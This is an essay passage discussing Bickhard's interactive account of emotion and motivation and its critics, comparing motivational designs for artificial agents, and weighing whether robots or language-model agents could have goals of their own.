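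Bickhard can explain grief as a response to uncertainty even when a widow has no doubt that her husband is dead, because interactive uncertainty concerns how to proceed. She can be certain of his death without knowing how to live with it. She may still lay two places at the table or reach for the phone to tell him some news. Years of living with him prepared her for interactions that are no longer possible, and each time she starts one, her preparation fails. This account describes early grief rather well. It also explains why grief can return at the first birthday or holiday after a death, when old anticipations come back.

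The explanation is less convincing years later, when the same woman may have rebuilt her life and know exactly how she will spend the anniversary of the death, but still be sad all day. Bickhard could say that some of her old anticipations survive and keep failing, but her sadness may be the only evidence that they do.

Dread raises a similar problem. A patient may know what a dentist is going to do, and that the only thing to do is sit still, yet dread it. The patient is not uncertain how to proceed. Bickhard could appeal to his treatment of pain as something nobody can successfully interact with. But if "uncertainty" covers every unpleasant thing that a person expects and cannot avoid, it no longer means incomplete preparation, and the claim that all negative emotions involve it becomes much less informative.

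Disgust may be the clearest counterexample to the claim that emotion is a response to uncertainty. Someone who opens a carton of sour milk knows at once to pour it away but still feels disgusted. A person can also feel content sitting with an old friend, with nothing to resolve. Bickhard might classify these states as sensations or moods, but he would need a reason beyond their not fitting the model. His account works best for fear, anxiety, frustration and interest, in which not knowing what to do is plainly part of the emotion.

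### What emotions feel like

The model describes what emotions do, and a reader may wonder how it accounts for feeling. Lundh admires *The Whole Person* but makes this his main criticism of the book. He finds its sections on emotion brief and its treatment of feeling even briefer. He would have liked a discussion of sentience, the capacity for subjective experiences such as pleasure, pain, thirst and the taste of food.

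Lundh quotes two passages in which Bickhard comes close to discussing the subject. In one, he describes experiencing as "a flow of anticipating of future potentialities". Lundh objects that this seems to reduce experience to a purely cognitive process. In the other, Bickhard discusses qualia, the qualities of experience, such as how a pain feels. He says that qualia are only implicit in primary experience, as potentialities that reflection can realize, and are in a sense "constructed in and by reflective analysis".

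Lundh concludes that, on Bickhard's view, only animals capable of reflection seem to have feelings. He calls this a very restrictive notion of sentience and contrasts it with the common hypothesis that all organisms capable of learning are sentient. If reflection begins at about age four, as Bickhard suggested in 2000, the restriction would also apply to younger children. A two-year-old who screams after a fall would be in pain, but the felt quality of that pain would still be only potential.

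Lundh's reading is a natural one. Bickhard could answer that the two-year-old does have an experience and merely can't yet attend to its qualities, which would be reasonable as a claim about attention. But a potentiality that reflection has not yet realized does not sound like something the child already feels.

The emotion model may offer Bickhard a better answer. At the start of the 2000 chapter, he calls emotion a "partially reflective" process, because an animal that has an emotion is interacting with its own internal state as well as with the world. If reflection comes in degrees, feeling might too, and a frightened lizard could have some feeling without being able to think about its fear. Bickhard does not make this connection in the passages Lundh quotes, and he would still have to explain why interacting with one's own uncertainty should feel like anything.

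## Building goal-directed agents: supplied rewards or self-maintaining activity

The 2000 chapter is about animals and people. Bickhard mentions machines only once, in passing, when he says that pointers in an ordinary computer could implement indications. The remark still raises the question of whether an engineer could build a machine with motives of the kind he describes, and whether those motives would belong to the machine or to its designer.

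### What Bickhard says about machines

In a footnote to the 2003 paper, Bickhard makes the same point about pointers, but adds that simple computer models are probably "radically inadequate" for understanding human mentality. Symbolic programs get their codes by converting inputs into symbols, and neural networks get theirs from training. He argues that in both cases the codes merely correspond to things, so both face the problems he finds in encodingism.

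Bickhard and Loren Terveen criticised AI research in *Foundational Issues in Artificial Intelligence and Cognitive Science* (1995). In the 2000 chapter, Bickhard cites the book for his claim that the interactive model resolves the frame problems. The frame problem was originally the difficulty of telling a reasoning program everything that an action leaves unchanged. For example, a robot that moves a cup should not have to work out that the walls are still the same colour.

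Bickhard answers that a representation's content can be implicit. A frog's indication that a tongue flick will lead to eating presupposes that no glass is in the way, along with countless other things, none of which the frog has to store. But this does not explain how the frog could know which indications to revise when something changes. A frog behind glass may discover that its indication is wrong only when the tongue flick fails.

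Elsewhere he argues that mechanism alone cannot account for representation or any other kind of normativity. In a chapter on social robots in *Robot sociality*, Bickhard (2017) considers the argument that, since simulating the running of a program is the same as running it, a good enough simulation of social life might be social life. He gives two reasons why the difference between real and simulated sociality could matter. Simulated sociality might lack some of the potential of the real kind, especially its potential to develop over time, and the difference bears on the ethics of how people and robots treat each other.

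He also discussed AI in a podcast interview, Brain Inspired's *BI 109 Mark Bickhard* (2021). One topic listed in the show notes is why the "encoding" view of representation hinders AI, though this wording is the host's. None of these remarks is a design for an agent, and the designs below come from other people.

### Information as a reward

Murayama and Jach want psychologists to model the computations behind motives. They agree with Bickhard that a high-level motive, such as a need for competence, does not cause behaviour. Their main example is a reward-learning model, in which an agent comes to prefer what has yielded reward and information counts as a reward.

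The agent first detects a gap in its knowledge and estimates how rewarding the missing information would be. If the estimate is high enough, the agent looks for the information. Finding it produces a reward, which raises the value the agent assigns to that kind of information in future. The new knowledge often exposes new gaps, and the cycle starts again.

As Murayama and Jach point out, such an agent keeps exploring as if it needed competence, although no part of the program represents that need. The model also separates two things that the word "need" combines. The agent explores because information is rewarding, and it stays with a subject for a long time because each answer leads to further questions. Researchers have built some models of this kind into robots, often to reproduce how infants explore. A programmer can run a reward-learning model and see what it does, whereas Bickhard's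 derivation of curiosity is a verbal outline.

Ozgan and Allen (2025), in *Motivational whack-a-mole*, object to this proposal from within Bickhard's framework. They accept that naming a need does not explain behaviour, but they think Murayama and Jach have replaced one large black box with several smaller ones. The model still consists of basic parts that something has to set in motion. They also argue that a model made of such parts cannot explain new kinds of behaviour, such as the changes in a child's understanding of other people. They propose Bickhard's view of motivation as selection instead.

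The claim about new behaviour seems too strong. Learning programs often produce behaviour that nobody programmed, and the agent's growing knowledge is an important part of this model. But the designer still decides what counts as a reward. Murayama and Jach ask whether information is rewarding because it is novel, because it reduces uncertainty or because of how much it changes what the agent believes. A programmer would have to choose the answer for the agent.

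In their reply to commentators, Murayama and Jach deny that they want to eliminate motives from psychology. They compare motives to the equator or the average person, which are useful in explanations but do not cause anything. They accept a milder reductionism, in which lower-level processes do whatever people credit a motive with doing, and argue that rejecting even this leads toward dualism, the view that mind and matter are separate. They also compare psychology to medicine, where a drug may work before anyone knows how, but knowing how would help researchers improve it.

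This is a good answer to anyone who objects to analysing the mind into parts. It does not answer Ozgan and Allen's complaint that the parts already presuppose motivation, but Murayama and Jach had largely conceded that point in their original article. Their model assumes that people choose to seek information with a high reward value, and they accept that one could call this a "motivation to seek rewarding information". They expect such assumptions to remain until researchers understand the basic biological or physical mechanisms that produce behaviour. Bickhard similarly assumes that the frog selects whatever serves its set points. But he can at least say that the frog has a set point for blood sugar because it would die without one.

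Two other commentators, André and Baumeister, argued that rewards cannot appeal to a computer because a computer is not sentient. Murayama and Jach replied that, unless dualism is true, some mental computation must produce the feeling that a reward is appealing. That is reasonable as a claim about people, but it does not follow that a program finds its reward appealing, since "reward" may only name a number that the programmer designed the program to increase.

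### Values attached to interactions

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer usually decides which states of the world are good. The IDEAL Course's *Interactional motivation in agents and robots* explains that to build an agent that seeks food, the designer rewards states in which the agent has reached food.

Georgeon (2012), in *Interactional Motivation*, presented an alternative he developed with James Marshall and Simon Gay, in which the designer attaches values to interactions instead of states. An interaction is an action together with its result, such as biting something and tasting good food. The designer gives this interaction a positive value, called a valence, without specifying which things in the world are food, so the agent can discover new things to eat.

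*Artificial Interactionism* (2022) describes the algorithm. At each step the agent selects an intended interaction, i, such as moving forward and touching something. The interaction that actually takes place, e, depends on the environment and may be moving forward and touching nothing. Because i and e belong to the same set of interactions, the agent can compare them directly. If e = i, the attempt has succeeded; otherwise it has failed. The agent never receives a description of its surroundings, so its only evidence about the world is the series of interactions it has carried out.

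The agent learns by recording pairs of successive interactions, then pairs of those pairs, and so on, building longer and longer sequences. When its recent interactions match the beginning of a stored sequence, the rest of that sequence becomes a candidate for what to do next. The agent follows a policy π(eₜ, Kₜ) → iₜ₊₁, where t is the current step and K is everything it has learned so far. The designer decides how it selects among the candidates. An agent that favours interactions it has seldom tried in similar circumstances looks curious, while one that favours interactions with a high valence looks like a pleasure-seeker.

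Like Bickhard's frog, this agent selects from what it anticipates and can detect for itself that an attempt has failed. But Bickhard gives set points a basic role, while *Artificial Interactionism* explicitly aims to do more than control a set point.

Gay and colleagues tested an early version on simulated sharks in a tank. Each shark can push itself forward, left or right, but starts with no information about what these movements do. Its visual field has 12 pixels covering 180 degrees, and it can detect adjacent solid blocks by touch. The designer gave a positive valence to eating, touching another shark and seeing a coloured object get bigger, and a negative valence to bumping into a block.

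The sharks explored the tank because they valued getting closer to coloured objects. They learned that they could eat violet tiles, bump into solid blocks and make contact with other sharks, which were grey. After that they tended to head for food and each other and to avoid the blocks. In a later version, a shark kept track of a violet tile behind it that it could no longer see. These demonstrations, set in a very simple world, show that an agent can learn what to pursue without being told which objects are valuable. They do not show that this design works better than others, and *Artificial Interactionism* does not compare the sharks with a reward learner.

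The designer decided that eating was good, even though nobody told the sharks that violet meant food. *Artificial Interactionism* acknowledges that the designer "indirectly defines what goals the agent will tend to reach". A defender of the design could reply that animals do not choose their basic preferences either. Evolution gave frogs a liking for flies, and it is not obvious why a preference should count for less because an engineer supplied it.

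Bickhard rejects Millikan's appeal to ancestry, so he cannot answer that evolution is special and must appeal to the organism as it is now. A bacterium needs sugar to continue existing, but the sharks do not need to eat, because they cannot starve. If the designer reversed the valence of eating, they would avoid the violet tiles and be no worse off. Interactional motivation therefore provides much of what Bickhard wants from action selection, but not his source of normativity.

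### Three designs for one robot

A hypothetical battery-powered robot makes these approaches easier to compare. It sweeps a warehouse at night and has two charging docks, but someone has unplugged the nearer one.

An engineer could give the robot a planner and a separate drive module. When the charge falls below 20 per cent, the drive module sets the goal of being at a dock, and the planner uses a map to find the way. If the dock is unplugged, the robot still meets its goal by reaching it, and stays there until the battery is flat. The engineer could add a check that the charge is rising, and later more checks for other faults. Bickhard would see this as the kind of improvised connection he criticises, between what a system represents and what moves it to act.

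A reward learner might gain points for clean floor and lose many for running out of charge. Over many nights it would learn that docking when its charge is low earns more points overall. At the unplugged dock, its charge fails to rise as usual, so the value it assigns to that dock falls and it eventually tries the other. The points also let it compare options on a single scale, such as another minute of sweeping against a trip to the dock, or the benefit of moving faster against the extra power it uses. Bickhard's account has trouble explaining effort because it lacks quantities like these.

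A robot built on Bickhard's model would have a set point for its charge. Detecting a dock would indicate that docking is possible and would raise the charge, and a low battery would favour that action. If the charge failed to rise, the robot would detect the mismatch and select something else. The engineer would not need to add a check, because the robot would have selected docking for the indicated rise in charge. But nothing in this design would make the robot sweep. The engineer would have to add another set point, perhaps for the amount of dust it detects, and a rule for what to do when the battery is low and the floor is dusty.

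The planner does worst in this example, but partly because its engineer chose a poor goal. If its goal were a rising charge, it could detect the fault just as quickly. A reward learner that predicted the results of its actions before choosing among them would also behave much like the agent with set points. Bickhard's model therefore supports the modest design advice to make selection, anticipation and error detection work together from the start. An engineer can follow it without accepting Bickhard's theory of representation.

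### Whether a machine could have goals of its own

A much stronger lesson one could draw from Bickhard's work is that only a system whose activity keeps it in existence has goals of its own. In *Normativity*, Allen and Bickhard (2011) ground representation in the normativity that emerges in far-from-equilibrium systems. If normativity has no other source, the sweeping robot has no goals of its own, however well it pursues its engineer's. This conclusion about the robot is an inference from their position.

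The robot does differ from an animal in the way the inference requires. When its battery runs flat, it stops, but its body stays intact, as an atom does when left alone. Somebody can recharge the robot a month later, whereas nobody can revive a frog that has starved to death.

But the robot also switches between sweeping and docking as conditions change, and docking keeps it running, which comes close to recursive self-maintenance. To exclude the robot, a defender of the stronger lesson has to distinguish keeping a machine running from keeping it in existence. The distinction is real, but it is less clear why having goals should depend on it. Many human goals have little to do with survival, and people sometimes die for them. Bickhard could reply that people develop such goals only because they are already organisms with more basic ones. That would explain how human goals arise, but it would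 not show that goals could not arise in another way.

The stronger lesson does not rule out artificial agents altogether, either. A machine that had to keep rebuilding its own parts to persist might qualify as one, but what it needed to keep itself going could conflict with the work its owner wanted it to do.

### Language models and their norms

In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) apply a similar standard to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They draw on embodied and enactive theories, which explain the mind through an organism's bodily activity in its environment. Like Bickhard, they use the example of a bacterium swimming toward sugar.

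They require an agent to sustain itself as something distinct from its surroundings and to get its norms from what it needs in order to persist. It must also be the source of what it does. When a nurse moves a patient, the patient benefits from the movement but is not performing an action.

Barandiaran and Almendros argue that a language model does not generate its own norms. In the first stage of training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model to better predict the next word in a text. Developers then train it further, for instance to give answers that people rate highly. In both stages, the standard of success comes from outside the model. The model also does not depend on meeting that standard to persist, the way a bacterium depends on finding food. Barandiaran and Almendros think its output looks purposeful because it learned from text that people wrote for a purpose.

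Developers turn language models into agents by adding memory, planning, checks on their output, tools such as web browsers, and sometimes other agents to work with. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that these additions bring a model closer to being the source of its actions, but deny that they give it norms of its own.

They also doubted how well such agents would perform. Small errors can accumulate without a person to correct them, so an agent that is 98 per cent accurate at making a cake might still mix in the eggshells and put the cake in the fridge. They reported that language models scored far below people on tests of agents' abilities. That assessment is now out of date, since agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

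This progress weakens one piece of Barandiaran and Almendros's evidence. They take a language model's failure to recognise its mistakes without prompting as a sign that it lacks norms. But a coding agent can run its program, read the error message and rewrite the faulty part without further instruction. It detects a failure and uses it to select its next action, much as the frog does after missing a fly. Even so, the program has to work because the user wants it to, and the agent's existence does not depend on whether it does.

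For this reason, competence alone cannot show whether an agent has goals of its own. An agent could meet every standard its users set without any of those standards being its own. A bacterium can do very little, yet it satisfies all of Barandiaran and Almendros's conditions. Poor test results therefore never supported their argument about norms, and good results do not refute it. An agent without its own norms may still pursue an assigned goal for a long time and with great skill, so it is not necessarily half-hearted or harmless.

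Some philosophers define agency without considering where an agent's norms come from. Barandiaran and Almendros discuss Luciano Floridi, who requires only that an agent be able to act without outside control or direction. By that definition, a language-model agent that works alone for a day probably counts as an agent, even if people supplied all its goals.
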